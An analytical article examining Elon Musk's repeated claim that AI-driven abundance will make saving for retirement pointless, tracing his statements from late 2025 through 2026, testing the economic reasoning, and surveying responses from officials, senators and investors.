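# Elon Musk's claim that superintelligence makes saving money pointless

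## What Musk posted and what would have to be true

Elon Musk, who runs the carmaker Tesla and the rocket company SpaceX and is the richest person in the world, says artificial intelligence will make goods and services so plentiful that people won't need to save for later life. He has said so since December 2025, when he told the investor Ray Dalio that there would be "no need to save money", as quoted in FairTax's *Musk predicts AI will create 'universal high income'*. He repeated the claim on 29 October 2026 on X, the social network he owns. "Saving money for the distant future is pointless," he wrote, "with the advent of super intelligent abundance." That sentence, also quoted in Landymore's *Elon Musk, Who is Hoarding Nearly a Trillion Dollars, Says Saving Money* (2026), was the whole post. It drew more than 2.8 million views and 4,000 comments in a day, according to VnExpress' *Elon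 Musk* (2026).

Musk was replying to a joke, which Dellinger (2026) quotes in *Elon Musk, a Guy Who Destroyed the Future for Millions, Advises You*. A user called @battleangelviv wrote of "justifying each of my questionable financial decisions" by "the fact that we're headed towards a future of abundance". The user added, "Don't be like, totally reckless, but also most of it won't matter", and ended with "in a few years anyway".

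Musk's reply differs from the joke in scope and timing. The user was excusing some loose spending, thought that most of it would not matter, and told readers not to overdo it. Musk wrote about saving in general, without the "most" or the caution. The omission is only weak evidence that he rejected those limits, since people who answer a joke seldom repeat the parts they agree with. He also wrote "the distant future" where the user had "a few years", so his claim is narrower than many of the headlines about it and, read strictly, does not apply to money kept for a broken boiler next winter.

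Musk's post gives no date, so a reader cannot tell whether "distant" means 2035 or 2065. For someone aged 55, the decision to save depends almost entirely on which it is. Musk offers no reason beyond the word "abundance" and does not explain how that abundance would reach a person with neither wages nor savings. InternetUA's *Ілон Маск закликав не накопичувати гроші на старість* (2026) also notes that he did not explain his position in detail. He makes no explicit exception for emergencies, which are a major reason people save.

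### What saving is for

Most people earn wages for about forty years and live for years afterward. Saving lets them spend some of those wages after they stop working. Economists call this life-cycle saving, and their models predict that most workers put it off until they earn more. American households roughly follow this pattern. *US Retirement and Education Savings* (2026), a yearbook chapter from ICI, the trade association for American investment funds, cites a 2022 government survey in which 24 percent of households in their twenties saved mainly for a home, family or education and 16 percent mainly for retirement. Among those aged 55 to 64, the figures were 8 and 38 percent.

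People also save against bad luck. In 2025, 34 percent of American adults who had not retired said their income varied from month to month, twice the share among retirees, according to the Federal Reserve's *Income and Expenses*. *Fed Survey Finds Americans Still Feel Financially Stable Despite Inflation Pressures* (2026) reports that 63 percent of adults could meet a $400 emergency with cash or its equivalent. Most of the others would have to borrow, sell something or leave the bill unpaid.

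Some people also save to leave money behind when they die. This motive is harder to measure, because money a parent saves for their children looks the same as money saved for a nursing home. ABC News' *Americans 75 and older are wealthiest age group, Fed survey finds* (2026) reports that families headed by someone 75 or older are now the wealthiest in the United States, according to a Federal Reserve survey. Rising share prices partly explain this, but the finding suggests that many people reach old age with a good deal unspent, whatever they are keeping it for.

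Retirees rely on several resources, which ICI pictures as a pyramid with Social Security, the US public pension, at its base. A 12.4 percent tax on wages, split equally between employers and employees, funds Social Security. Terzo (2026) calculates in *Elon Musk, Worth More Than $900 Billion, Says Saving for Retirement Is* that the average retired worker's monthly benefit of $2,095 falls to about $1,892 after the standard premium for Medicare, the public health insurance for older people. ICI estimates that Social Security replaces 91 percent of lifetime earnings for very low earners, 49 percent for those in the middle and 32 percent for those at the top of the taxable range.

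The home comes next, since a retiree who has paid off the mortgage lives rent-free. ICI places workplace plans above it. Some of these promise a fixed pension. Others, such as the 401(k), are accounts that the worker and usually the employer pay into, and the payout depends on how the investments do. Individual retirement accounts and other assets make up the rest. American households had $49.1 trillion earmarked for retirement at the end of 2025. In a study that followed people to the age of 72, ICI's economists found that 97 percent had Social Security, directly or through a spouse, and 75 percent had income from workplace plans, annuities or individual accounts. Private saving therefore extends well beyond the rich, though the poorest rely on it least. Social Security depends on taxing wages, and there may be fewer wages to tax if machines do most of the work.

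### Terms

Superintelligence is AI that exceeds human ability at nearly all intellectual tasks. Musk often uses a higher threshold. Miami Herald's *Elon Musk has a shocking message on 401(k)s and Social Security* quotes his forecast that AI will surpass "the intelligence of all humans combined" by 2030. He expects this to lead to what he calls abundance, a future in which AI and robots make things so cheaply that "anyone can have whatever stuff they want", as quoted in Market Realist's *Elon Musk says people shouldn't save up for retirement*. Along with abundance, he describes a universal high income, a government payment large enough to live well on, whereas the more familiar universal basic income would cover only necessities.

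Capital means things that produce income for their owner, such as machines, buildings, land and company shares. An investment's real return is what it earns after subtracting inflation. A fund that grows 7 percent in a year when prices rise 3 percent has a real return of just under 4 percent. At a steady real return of 4 percent, $1,000 grows in thirty years to about $3,240 in today's purchasing power.

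Musk argued in June 2026, according to VnExpress, that output would grow faster than the supply of money and prices would fall. Falling prices raise the real return on savings. If prices halve, a dollar kept in a drawer buys twice as much, so his prediction seems like a reason to save more.

His argument still holds up because of marginal utility, the value to a person of one more dollar, which falls as the person gets richer. A hundred dollars matters a great deal to someone living on $1,892 a month and not at all to Musk. In a common textbook version, the value of an extra dollar is inversely proportional to what the person spends, so someone who spends $200,000 a year gets a tenth as much from it as someone who spends $20,000.

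Together, these two ideas imply that a dollar is worth saving if its real growth multiplied by its marginal utility later exceeds its marginal utility now. At the 4 percent return, a dollar becomes about $3.24 after thirty years. In the textbook version, ignoring impatience, a person therefore gains from saving one more dollar as long as they expect to spend less than 3.24 times as much in thirty years as they do today. Musk is right that someone who expects to be ten times richer regardless of what they save should save less, and such a person may reasonably borrow. But saving is "pointless" only if the saved dollar will be worth next to nothing to the saver in every future they need to worry about.

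### Four conditions

For that to be so, four things have to hold.

1. Abundance comes before the person needs the money. If it comes ten years after their last pay cheque, savings have to carry them through those ten years.
2. The person gets a share without owning anything. If the gains go to the owners of companies, land and machines, savings are how an ordinary person becomes one of the owners.
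3. What the person needs becomes cheap. If robots make furniture for almost nothing while the rent on a flat near the hospital stays where it is, savings pay the rent.
4. All this is certain enough to give up the protection of savings. If there is a real chance that it goes wrong, savings are insurance, and people insure houses that they do not expect to burn down.

Abundance could mean two different futures, depending on whether people who own nothing get a share. Output soars equally in both, but in shared abundance everyone gets a good living from it, while in owner-only abundance the gains go to those who hold capital. A person with no savings does well in the first and may be destitute in the second. Value Research, an investment research firm, considers owner-only abundance more likely and reverses Musk's advice, because if pay from work shrinks, shares in the companies that own the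 machines become an ordinary person's only real claim on what the machines make. This conclusion suits a firm whose readers are investors, but the reasoning is sound provided that governments do not step in to spread the gains, and Musk expects that they will.

Certainty differs from the other conditions because it concerns how sure a person can be of the timing, the share and the prices all at once. Someone who gave each a 90 percent chance, and treated them as independent, would give all three together a 73 percent chance. They are probably not independent (a government rich enough to pay everyone well might also build a lot of housing), so the combined chance would be somewhat higher. But it could not be higher than 90 percent, and most people would pay to avoid even a one in ten chance of an old age without money.

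Even without abundance, saving for retirement would be pointless if humanity were about to die out. Nate Soares, the president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which studies the dangers of advanced AI, said in October 2026 that he had paid nothing into his retirement account for a decade. According to VnExpress, he thinks it more likely than not that humanity will be gone within ten years. In that case nobody would need a pension, and it wouldn't matter who gets a share or what stays expensive. But the argument still depends on how certain the outcome is, since a person who gives humanity a 60 percent chance of dying out still has a 40 percent chance of growing old and needing savings.

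### Three claims that coverage ran together

Much of the commentary on the post treated three claims as one: that money will disappear, that saving for retirement will become unnecessary, and that people should stop saving now.

Musk has made the claim about money elsewhere. Fortune (2026) reports that in June, when the entrepreneur Peter Diamandis said money was starting to have less value just as Musk became a trillionaire, Musk agreed ("Yeah, pretty much"). According to VnExpress, he said on a 20 October podcast that traditional money would still exist but would no longer matter, and that value would be measured in mass and power or energy. The 29 October post does not mention any of this, yet PCWPlus' *Elon Musk szerint teljesen felesleges félrerakni a pénzünket* told Hungarian readers that Musk says nobody will have to use money in the coming age.

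Even if that happened, savings would not necessarily become useless. A society that measured value in energy would still have to divide a scarce resource, and the owners of power stations would have an advantage. Retirement savings are also mostly held in assets other than money, such as shares, which would still be claims on what companies produce if the dollar disappeared. ICI reports that at the end of 2023, Americans in their twenties held 90 percent of their 401(k) balances in shares, and those in their sixties held 61 percent.

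The claim about retirement comes from a podcast in January, on which Musk told listeners not to worry about "squirreling money away for retirement in 10 or 20 years", as Fortune (2026) quotes him. (The 10 or 20 years may be when the listener retires or when saving stops mattering.) Gizmodo also quotes the condition he attached, "If any of the things that we've said are true". The October post has no "if", no number of years and no mention of retirement. Terzo nevertheless adds a deadline of 10 to 20 years, and IBTimes UK's *Billionaire Elon Musk Remarks That Saving Money Is 'Pointless'* (2026) presents the post as a conditional claim about retirement.

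Retirement saving would become irrelevant only if many of Musk's predictions came true together, and in time. Taken literally, the "any" in his January condition means that one correct prediction would be enough. But one of the predictions he made on the podcast, according to Market Realist, was that within five years medical care would be better than anyone has today. Even if that came true, people would still have to pay rent.

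Dellinger's headline presents the post as advice to stop saving now. That reading is not unfair, since Musk himself called his January remark a recommendation. Of the three claims, this is the one that matters to wage earners, and it does not follow from the other two. Pavithran, in *Elon Musk's bold AI prediction*, shifts among all three but still tells readers not to take Musk's comments as a reason to stop saving.

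Even someone who believes saving will become unnecessary needs to know when before deciding to stop now. Suppose shared abundance were certain to arrive in 2050 and no sooner. A woman who is 30 in 2026 would be 54 by then and could skip saving for retirement. A man who is 60 in 2026 and stops work at 67 would first have seventeen years of retirement to pay for, so the forecast would be no reason for him to stop saving.

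The person also needs to be nearly certain of the forecast. Suppose abundance by 2036 is only probable, and the woman of 30 stops saving. If it doesn't arrive, she starts again at 40, having skipped the contributions that had the longest to grow. At a real return of 4 percent, each $1,000 she did not save at 30 leaves her about $3,240 short at 60.

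## What Musk has said about saving since December 2025

Musk has told people not to save at least three times: in a reply on X in December 2025, on a podcast released in January 2026 and in the October post. In between, he talked more often about money itself losing its importance, mostly in long interviews. Most of his reasons, dates and doubts come from those interviews.

He had already set out the idea on 30 November 2025 on *People by WTF*, a podcast hosted by the entrepreneur Nikhil Kamath, according to a transcript from The Singju Post. Royle (2025), in *Bad luck, six-figure earners*, quotes him as saying that "money disappears as a concept". He called money "a database for labor allocation", apparently meaning that wages steer people towards the work others will pay for. Money would not be needed for this if machines did all the work. He did not say when money would disappear, but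 he thought work would be optional in less than 20 years, perhaps in as few as 10. His favourite picture of such a world is Iain M. Banks's Culture novels, in which AI provides citizens with almost anything they want.

### The reply to Dalio and the Moonshots podcast

Musk made the first remark about saving on 17 December 2025, after Ray Dalio announced that he would follow the computer billionaire Michael Dell and his wife Susan in donating to Trump Accounts. Fox Business describes these as new savings and investment accounts for newborns and young Americans. Dalio said the accounts offered "a path towards financial independence", according to Fortune (2025). Musk replied that the Dells had made "a nice gesture" but that there would be "no poverty in the future and so no need to save money". He added, "There will be universal high income."

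Musk gave no date or condition. The date matters little for a child born that month, who turns 65 in 2090. Abundance could arrive forty years later than he expects and still be in time for that child's old age, which makes babies the easiest case for his claim. InternetUA reports that he has also promised to give every child in the United States one share of SpaceX. It is unclear whether he will do it, but the promise seems inconsistent with his reply to Dalio, since a share is the sort of asset that a Trump Account holds.

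In January he extended the claim to adults. Gizmodo's *World's Richest Man Says Don't Bother Saving for Retirement* describes an exchange on *Moonshots*, Peter Diamandis's podcast. Diamandis asked whether the government would tax the profits of automated companies and use them to pay everyone an income. Musk "hemmed and hawed", in Gizmodo's words, and then gave his "side recommendation" not to worry about saving for retirement in 10 or 20 years. "It won't matter," he said. After an awkward pause, he added that this held if "any of the things that we've said are true".

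Gizmodo's writer is openly hostile to Musk, so the description of Musk's manner may be unkind. When Diamandis asked who would pay people once they had no wages, Musk didn't answer and instead told listeners not to save. Diamandis then suggested that people would get housing, healthcare and entertainment directly.

Musk also said on the podcast that artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that matches people at most mental work, would arrive "next year in '26", so the conversation must date from 2025 and his 10 or 20 years would end in about 2035 or 2045. He promised people more than he had in December, a "universal 'you can have whatever you want' income", as Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026) reports in *Elon Musk says saving for retirement is irrelevant*. He was less sure that people would enjoy it. "Is that actually the future you want?" he asked, since it would mean "that your job won't matter".

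### Debt and the supply of money

On 5 February Musk discussed the national debt in an interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel and John Collison, a founder of the payments company Stripe. He said the United States was "1,000% going to go bankrupt" without AI and robots, according to Ma (2026), in *Elon Musk warns the U.S. is ‘1,000% going to go bankrupt’*. Musk pointed out that interest on the debt of $38.5 trillion costs about $1 trillion a year, more than the military budget. He was talking about the government's finances, but the remark matters to savers because it describes what he expects if AI and robots don't bring abundance.

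He posted about universal high income again in April. Fortune's 26 April article on retirement is a reissue of a 12 January story about the *Moonshots* podcast, not coverage of that post.

In June, just after SpaceX's stock market listing had made him a trillionaire, Musk told Diamandis that money "will stop being relevant" (Rogelberg, 2026). In the same conversation, he predicted that output would outgrow the supply of money and prices would fall. According to VnExpress, he also argued that the supply of money would not grow because robots rather than people would be doing the work.

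### The Economist interview and the autumn

Musk gave his firmest date in a 90-minute interview with Zanny Minton Beddoes, the editor of The Economist, at a Tesla factory in Texas. The interview went online on Thursday 23 July, according to Gizmodo's *Elon Musk Melts Down Over Perfectly Normal Questions in Wild New Interview*. The Economist's *Elon Musk gives future-gazing vision for humanity* reports him as saying that AI systems may surpass the sum of human intelligence within five years, and that within ten, robots will help bring such "amazing abundance" that money becomes meaningless.

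Musk named the year in reply to a question about how his companies would make money, according to a machine transcript from Cockatoo, a transcription service. Beddoes said people buy his shares because they expect profits, and asked whether he planned to sell robots. "I'll make another prediction," Musk said. "Money won't matter in 2036."

Taken literally, Musk's remark is a reason to sell Tesla shares. Suppose a company's profits grow 5 percent a year and investors demand a return of 8 percent. Profits more than ten years away then account for (1.05 ÷ 1.08)¹⁰, or about three-quarters, of the company's value. If those profits will be worth nothing to anyone, the shares should trade at about a quarter of what they otherwise would. Musk has not drawn this conclusion, and his Tesla pay package, which could be worth $1 trillion, depends partly on delivering a million humanoid robots. He may not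 have thought the remark through, but more likely he meant something weaker than that money and shares will be worthless.

"What do you want money for? You want money for goods and services," Musk said in the interview (Lichtenberg, 2026, *Elon Musk’s vision of a post-money future got mocked*). He argued that once machines make more of both than people can use, money will have no purpose. He predicted that falling prices would then be the main economic problem.

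He also made an exception for events such as a nuclear war, and warned that by 2036 people may no longer be in charge. According to Ramesh (2026), in *"Money won't matter in 2036" Elon Musk predicts*, Musk said humans will naturally lose control if the gap between AI and humans becomes much wider than the gap between humans and chimpanzees. (Ramesh describes the second gap as between AI and chimpanzees, which is probably a slip.) Musk could see no way to stop this and chose "to look on the bright side". This is an odd basis for financial advice, because if people are not in charge, their income depends on what the machines, or whoever directs them, decide to give them.

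He sounded less certain in an interview that the state-owned China Media Group released on 26 September. "My prediction is that there will be effectively universal high income," he said, and "it's not clear to me that money will even matter". *Elon Musk says money might 'not even matter' in the future* (Fore, 2026) reports that he expected a billion humanoid robots no later than the next decade. "If you want a castle, robots will build you a castle," he said, and they would also look after children, teach and care for elderly parents.

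Three days later, on 29 September, Musk spoke to reporters at the White House beside President Trump. Kanchwala (2026) quotes his hedged prediction in the headline, *'Most Likely Outcome Is An Age Of Abundance'*. Musk also said that robots and superintelligence would give everyone "better medical care than anyone here, including me". A reporter called out, "Not if they haven't got a job," according to Stanciuc (2026), in *"AI, or SI, pardon me" will give you better healthcare*. "Jobs have always changed," Musk replied, adding that whole buildings of people once worked out bank interest by hand.

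That answer does not fit what he had told The Economist in July, that AI would do every job better than people except being human. The clerks who lost their work to computers could move to jobs that computers couldn't do, but there may be few such jobs left if machines become better at everything. And if jobs only change, people will still earn wages, and money will keep the role in allocating labour that he told Kamath it would lose. He could hold both views if he meant that jobs change first and become optional later, but he did not say so.

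On 20 October, Musk returned to the national debt on the first episode of *The Builders*, a podcast by his biographer Walter Isaacson. He said that only AI and robots could solve it and that the country would not do so by trying to save, according to iProUP's *Elon Musk dice que ahorrar para la jubilación no tiene sentido* (2026). "Save" here refers to government spending. He also said on the podcast that traditional money would continue to exist but would not matter. Nine days later he wrote the post about saving.

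### November and December

Musk seems to have said nothing new about saving in November, though some headlines suggest he did. On 2 November, IBTimes UK's *Elon Musk, Worth $868.5b, Claims Saving Money Is 'Pointless' in AI Future* (2026) presented his October post as a renewed claim about retirement savings. InternetUA ran a similar article that day. On 13 November, iProUP wrote that he "insists" on the idea, citing the October post and quotations from earlier podcasts.

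Musk spoke again, mainly about debt, in an interview with the podcaster Tim Pool released on Sunday 6 December. *Elon Musk Claims Only 'Superintelligence Robots' Can Prevent 'Total Societal Collapse'* (Welch, 2026) quotes him as saying, "The only solution to not going bankrupt is superintelligence robots." His warning had escalated since February from bankruptcy to the collapse of society.

The reports of that interview contain less about money. bankingnews.gr's *«Βόμβα» Musk* (2026) says he expects energy to replace the dollar, and expects billions of robots within 10 to 15 years. Money.pl's *Elon Musk o "epickim dochodzie" i przyszłości AI* (2026) reports that he promised a "universal epic income" within a decade. An AI-written summary at HuffPost Greece says robots may make the traditional monetary system obsolete in the same period, but it carries a warning that such summaries can contain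 mistakes.

| Date | Setting | On saving or money | Deadline | Condition or hedge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30 Nov 2025 | *People by WTF* | Money "disappears as a concept" | None for money; work optional in 10 to 20 years | If AI and robots can meet all human needs |
| 17 Dec 2025 | Reply to Dalio on X | "No need to save money" | None | None |
| Jan 2026 | *Moonshots* | Saving for retirement "won't matter" | 10 or 20 years | If "any" of the predictions is true |
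| June 2026 | Talk with Diamandis | Money "will stop being relevant" | None reported | Output outgrows the money supply |
| 23 July 2026 | The Economist | "Money won't matter" | 2036 | No catastrophe such as nuclear war |
| 26 Sept 2026 | China Media Group | Money may not matter | None for money | "Not clear to me" |
| 29 Sept 2026 | White House | Universal high income | None reported | "Most likely" outcome |
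| 20 Oct 2026 | *The Builders* | Money exists but does not matter | None reported | None reported |
| 29 Oct 2026 | Post on X | Saving for the distant future is "pointless" | None | None |
| 6 Dec 2026 | Tim Pool interview | Monetary system may become obsolete | Within a decade | "May" |

### What changed

In January Musk said "10 or 20 years", which allowed for 2045, but in July he said "2036". A woman who plans to stop work in 2038 would have to pay for seven years of retirement if the date is 2045, and none if it is 2036. Musk has missed many earlier deadlines, which is a reason to take 2045 seriously.

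Musk made the claim without any condition in both posts on X, but in most of the interviews he qualified it with "if", "most likely" or "not clear to me". The interviews are probably the better guide to what he believes, because short posts leave little room for caveats, though the posts are what most people see.

It is unclear how sure Musk is, since "most likely" could mean 95 percent or 55 percent. The alternatives he describes include national bankruptcy, social collapse and people losing control of the machines. Savings might not help much in some of these cases, because dollars would be unreliable if the government that issues them were bankrupt, but they would help a great deal if the robots arrived fifteen years later than he expects.

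Musk has not settled on whether money will survive. In November 2025 he said it would disappear. By September 2026 he said only that its survival was doubtful, and in October he said it would still exist but be unimportant. By December, if the Greek reports are right, he was saying that energy would replace the dollar.

### How abundance is supposed to come about

Musk has never set out the whole argument in one place, but his statements fit together into six steps.

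First, Musk predicts that AI will become more intelligent than all humans combined. In January he was "confident" that this would happen by 2030, and in July he said it may happen within five years. He thinks part of the economic effect is already possible, since AI could do "half or more" of the jobs that don't involve "shaping atoms", his phrase for physical work.

Musk expects robots to then take over the physical work, which they can do around the clock, and eventually to outnumber people. His argument depends on this step because intelligence alone cannot lay bricks or lift a patient out of bed. He also has the most money at stake in this step, because Tesla is developing a humanoid robot called Optimus.

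Third, output grows beyond what people can consume. That assumes people's wants have a limit, or at least that robots can keep up with them. Robots might quarry the stone and build the castle's walls for almost nothing, but they cannot make more hills near Edinburgh to put castles on. Royle raises the same difficulty when she asks who would get the larger home in the better location if money disappeared.

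Prices fall in the fourth step, and Musk seems to combine two reasons for this. One is cost. Diamandis said on *Moonshots* that the cost of labour and intelligence would go "to nothing", which would make whatever robots produce cheap compared with other things. The other is the amount of money in circulation. Economists write the relation as

P = M × V ÷ Y

where P is the general level of prices, M the amount of money, V the number of times a year that each dollar changes hands, and Y the quantity of goods and services produced. If Y doubles while M and V stay the same, prices halve.

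According to VnExpress, Musk argued in June that the money supply would stop growing because robots would do the work. This argument is weak because employers pay wages out of money that already exists. New money comes mainly from bank lending and central banks, and both can continue when robots replace workers. Most central banks aim for prices to rise slowly, so they would probably respond to falling prices by making more money available. Robots could make general deflation possible, but whether it happens would depend largely on policy.

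In the fifth step, the government pays everyone a universal high income. Musk has explained this step least, and he changed the subject when Diamandis asked him about it directly. The equation does suggest how it might work. If an economy spends $100 a year on 100 loaves of bread, with every dollar changing hands once a year, each loaf costs a dollar. If robots raise output to 400 loaves and spending stays at $100, the price falls to 25 cents. But the government could instead create $300 and give it to people without causing inflation, because the price would stay at a dollar.

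But the government could do this only once. The new money would keep circulating, so if the government created another $300 the next year without more bread to match, prices would rise. New money can therefore pay for an income only while output keeps growing. After that, the income would have to come from taxes or some other source. Even while output grows, the sums might never be large enough to live well on.

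The same example applies to what Musk says about debt. Suppose the government of this economy owes $120. If output quadruples and prices fall to a quarter of their level, national income is still $100 and the debt is still 120 percent of it, though people could buy more bread and might accept higher taxes. If the government creates enough money to hold prices steady, income rises to $400 and the debt falls to 30 percent of it. So the robots would shrink the debt as Musk hopes only if prices did not fall as he predicts. He predicts both in his interviews, but the more prices fall, the less the debt shrinks relative to income.

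Finally, money loses its importance, because people can get what they want without having to think about the price.

### If money vanishes, what is the income paid in?

Promising everyone a high income conflicts with predicting the end of money, because an income is normally an amount of money. If money became worthless, a high income would buy no more than a low one, so a high income can buy people a good life only if money still works.

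Musk may be using "income" loosely, to mean a standard of living. In September he spoke of "effectively" a universal high income, and a "you can have whatever you want" income does not sound like a monthly payment. On that reading, machines would supply homes and medical care directly, as Diamandis suggested. But somebody would have to decide who got which home, and Musk has not said what would replace prices in making that decision.

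He may also have two stages in mind, with governments paying people while automation spreads and money fading away after that. This would remove the contradiction, though he has not described such a sequence.

Most of his statements fit the reading that money continues to exist but people stop caring about having more of it. In that future, goods are cheap and everyone receives enough money to buy them, so another dollar adds very little to anyone's life. This reading agrees with what he told Isaacson, and it gives him a reason to call saving pointless even if the dollar survives. It would also explain why he can make such predictions and still want to be paid in shares. Somewhat similarly, households in a rich city pay for metered tap water, but few store it because more comes whenever they turn on the tap.

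But people store water where the supply is unreliable. Until the payments start, money matters as much as it does now, and more to anyone whose wages have stopped.

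## How officials, technology leaders and the press responded

On 27 July 2026, four days after The Economist released its interview with Musk, Fox News host Sean Hannity asked US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent whether he believed that wealth from AI would make ordinary retirement saving unnecessary. "I do, but I think I would change the timeline," Bessent answered, according to Raw Story's *Bessent says Americans won't need retirement savings* (2026). He called Musk "normally early" and "so far ahead of the curve".

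Bessent did not tell anyone to stop saving, and he gave no date of his own. But if Musk is normally early, abundance will presumably take longer than Musk thinks. An X user whom Lichtenberg quotes put Musk's usual error at "about 10–15 years". That is only one person's impression, but it would move Musk's date from 2036 to between 2046 and 2051. Someone who retires in 2036 would still have to pay for those extra years, so Bessent's change to the timeline reverses Musk's advice for people near retirement, even though Bessent said he agreed with it.

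Bessent also said that a quarter of the jobs that exist in 2026 did not exist in 2000. If he is right, new work has been replacing old work, which is nearly the opposite of what Musk predicts. His point has little to do with saving, however, because people in new kinds of jobs still grow old. He had made much the same point against Musk eight months earlier, telling Fox News in November 2025, "I think there's always going to be work" (quoted in Bose, 2025, *Bessent Disagrees With Musk's 'Optional Work' Future*). He said the country no longer has lift operators, but nobody had expected people to work in an Apple Store.

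He may believe both things. If people keep working and their wages grow quickly, taxes on those wages could pay for generous public pensions, and private saving would matter less. That would fit his promise in June that older people would not pay more tax or receive smaller benefits. Lichtenberg (2026) reports in *10,000 Boomers a day, $39 trillion in debt, and no benefit cuts* that he was relying on economic growth to keep that promise. The trustees of Social Security expect its main fund to run out in 2032, so the promise also gives him a reason to welcome forecasts of very fast growth.

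Meanwhile, Bessent was encouraging Americans to save and invest. In April he met a group of older Americans to discuss financial literacy, the Associated Press reported in *Bessent wants Americans to avoid easy-money traps and invest in financial literacy* (2026). In July, soon after the launch of Trump Accounts, he prepared a speech for the government's Financial Literacy and Education Commission. According to *Remarks by Secretary of the Treasury Scott Bessent*, 7 million children had enrolled, and the Treasury would put $1,000 into the account of every child born during the President's term. Bessent wanted to build an "ownership economy" because 38 percent of households have no money in shares.

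At a real return of 4 percent, $1,000 invested for a baby born in 2026 would grow to about $12,800 by the time the child is 65, in 2091, long after Musk expects money to stop mattering. Bessent is not acting as though saving were about to become pointless. His policy makes sense if he is unsure of the forecast, or if he thinks ordinary people will need to own shares to benefit if it comes true.

### Senators and Sam Altman

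Over the next few days, a Raw Story reporter asked senators about the claim. *'Delusional': Elon Musk's latest vow bashed as pie in the sky* (2026) reports that members of both parties dismissed it and that the outlet found none who agreed.

Pete Ricketts, a Nebraska Republican, said, "I would recommend that Americans still plan for retirement," and added that they should use their retirement accounts to do it. He had not seen the details of what Musk or Bessent had said. John Boozman, an Arkansas Republican, said he didn't "have a clue what they were talking about".

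Josh Hawley, a Missouri Republican who often criticises technology companies, laughed at the idea. "I'd just be satisfied if it didn't take all the jobs," he said. He added that it would be great if AI created new jobs and higher wages, but that he had seen no evidence of that. He and Mark Warner, a Democrat, have proposed a law to collect data on the jobs that AI creates and destroys.

These quick answers, given in the corridors and lifts of the Capitol, are poor evidence about what AI will do, and Boozman was not assessing the forecast at all. They are more useful as evidence about politics, because Congress would have to approve a universal high income, and in July its members were still asking for figures on job losses. Anyone who stops saving because they expect the government to pay them is relying on a law that Ricketts and Hawley gave no sign of preparing.

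Sam Altman, who co-founded OpenAI with Musk and later fell out with him, was at the Capitol that week to meet senators. "I don't think that's right," he told Raw Story. His disagreement carries some weight because he also profits from high expectations of AI, but he is Musk's rival and may enjoy contradicting him. His answer is too short to show whether he rejects the date, the promise that everyone will share in the gains, or the idea that people could safely do without savings.

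### Khosla's condition

Vinod Khosla, the founder of the investment firm Khosla Ventures, gave a fuller reply. Many people online were making fun of the Economist interview, but Khosla wrote on X that he would "modify" Musk's prediction. Money won't matter in 2036, he wrote, "only if the politics permits this great abundance". Lichtenberg reports that he linked to an essay he had published in 2024, *AI: Dystopia or Utopia?*

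Khosla largely agrees with Musk about the technology. He argues in the essay that the microprocessor and the internet helped people do more with their brains, whereas AI can think for them. He therefore expects it to be able to replace most jobs in health care, law, retail and other fields. The extra output could in theory give everyone a comfortable life.

But Khosla warns that AI could produce a world in which "a small elite thrives" while everyone else lives with economic instability. He thinks the danger is greatest in a democracy without a deliberate policy. Lower wages, lost jobs and falling prices could all deepen inequality. Falling prices can hurt a family whose wages fall too, because it still owes the same mortgage. Khosla favours a universal basic income but does not predict that governments will introduce one. He says the outcome depends on whether politicians will tackle "the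 severe redistribution problem pure capitalism may create".

He has held this view since at least 2014, when, according to Lichtenberg, he warned that AI would bring both abundance and a large gap between rich and poor. At an event at Stanford, he predicted five years of rising productivity and cost-cutting, followed by a "deflationary decade". If the five years began in 2026, the decade would run from about 2031 to 2041, with Musk's 2036 in the middle. A worker who lost their job during the cost-cutting would need savings at that time.

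Khosla's reply is therefore a weaker endorsement than it appears. His "only if" means that favourable politics is necessary, but it may not be enough. Anyone who accepts his version has to predict what both governments and AI will do, and governments have shown few signs of preparing for abundance.

One person replied that the idea was "beyond ridiculous" because police officers, firefighters, doctors and nurses would not work for free. Musk could answer that robots will do those jobs. But if hospitals still need some human nurses in 2036, they will have to pay them with something they can spend, so money will still matter.

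### The October post

Most journalists' commentary was hostile when Musk repeated the claim on 29 October. Landymore, writing that afternoon for the technology site Futurism, accused Musk of staggering hypocrisy and "delusional optimism" about AI. Dellinger followed in Gizmodo the next day with a longer attack on his record in government. Terzo was milder, contrasting his forecast with the bills retirees have to pay now and noting that he has admitted the transition could be "bumpy".

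Outlets in the United Arab Emirates, Hungary, Ukraine and Argentina also covered the post, but many of their articles repeated the views of two American writers. Pavithran, in the Emirates, cited Futurism for the post, and in Ukraine, Finance.ua's *Ілон Маск радить не заощаджувати гроші* (2026) relied on Futurism for what Musk had said in January. In Hungary, PCWPlus used the same two examples that Dellinger had used the day before, Musk's pay and his cost-cutting in government.

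Pavithran stands out for explaining Musk's reasoning without ridicule before listing questions Musk has not answered, such as who will own the machines and how governments would pay for a high income. In Argentina, iProUP advised readers to keep saving, but the figure it cited in support was that only 35 percent of people in the United States feel confident about their retirement plans.

Politicians seem to have paid little attention to the October post. The senators' comments date from July and concern Bessent's answer and Musk's earlier remarks. Musk wrote the post five days before the midterm elections, when senators had other matters to discuss, and it added little to the claims they had already dismissed. Unions had an obvious interest in a claim about wages and pensions, but they do not appear to have joined the argument over the post.

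Musk had few outright defenders. Bessent came closest, though he had a reservation about the date, and Khosla agreed only conditionally. According to TMZ's *Senators Say It's Anti-Capitalist to Oppose Elon Musk's Trillionaire Status* (2026), Republican senators Cynthia Lummis and Thom Tillis argued in June that nobody can be a capitalist and attack Musk just for being a trillionaire. They were defending his right to his fortune, which a person could accept while thinking his forecast absurd.

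### How rich is Musk?

Articles about the post gave different figures for Musk's wealth. Terzo put it at $924 billion on 29 October, and IBTimes UK at $868.5 billion four days later. Dellinger called him a trillionaire, and Landymore called him a "sometimes-trillionaire".

These descriptions can be reconciled, because most of Musk's fortune consists of shares in SpaceX and Tesla and changes with their prices. He passed a trillion dollars when SpaceX listed its shares in June and later fell below it. Terzo took her figure from a Bloomberg newsletter of 11 July, so it was more than three months old. A fall from $924 billion to $868.5 billion is only 6 percent.

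Estimates of Musk's wealth can also differ over shares that he has been promised but does not yet fully own, and the value of those shares changes. Dellinger says Musk's 2018 Tesla pay award is worth $139 billion, but links to a Reuters story with a headline figure of $56 billion. None of these differences affects the argument about saving, because another $100 billion would not change how Musk lives.

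### Does he act as if he believes it?

Dellinger asks why a man who expects abundance would go to court over $139 billion. PCWPlus makes the same objection but wrongly says that Musk took Tesla's leaders to court. A shareholder sued to cancel the award, and Musk appealed. He won on 19 December 2025, two days after telling Ray Dalio that there would be no need to save money.

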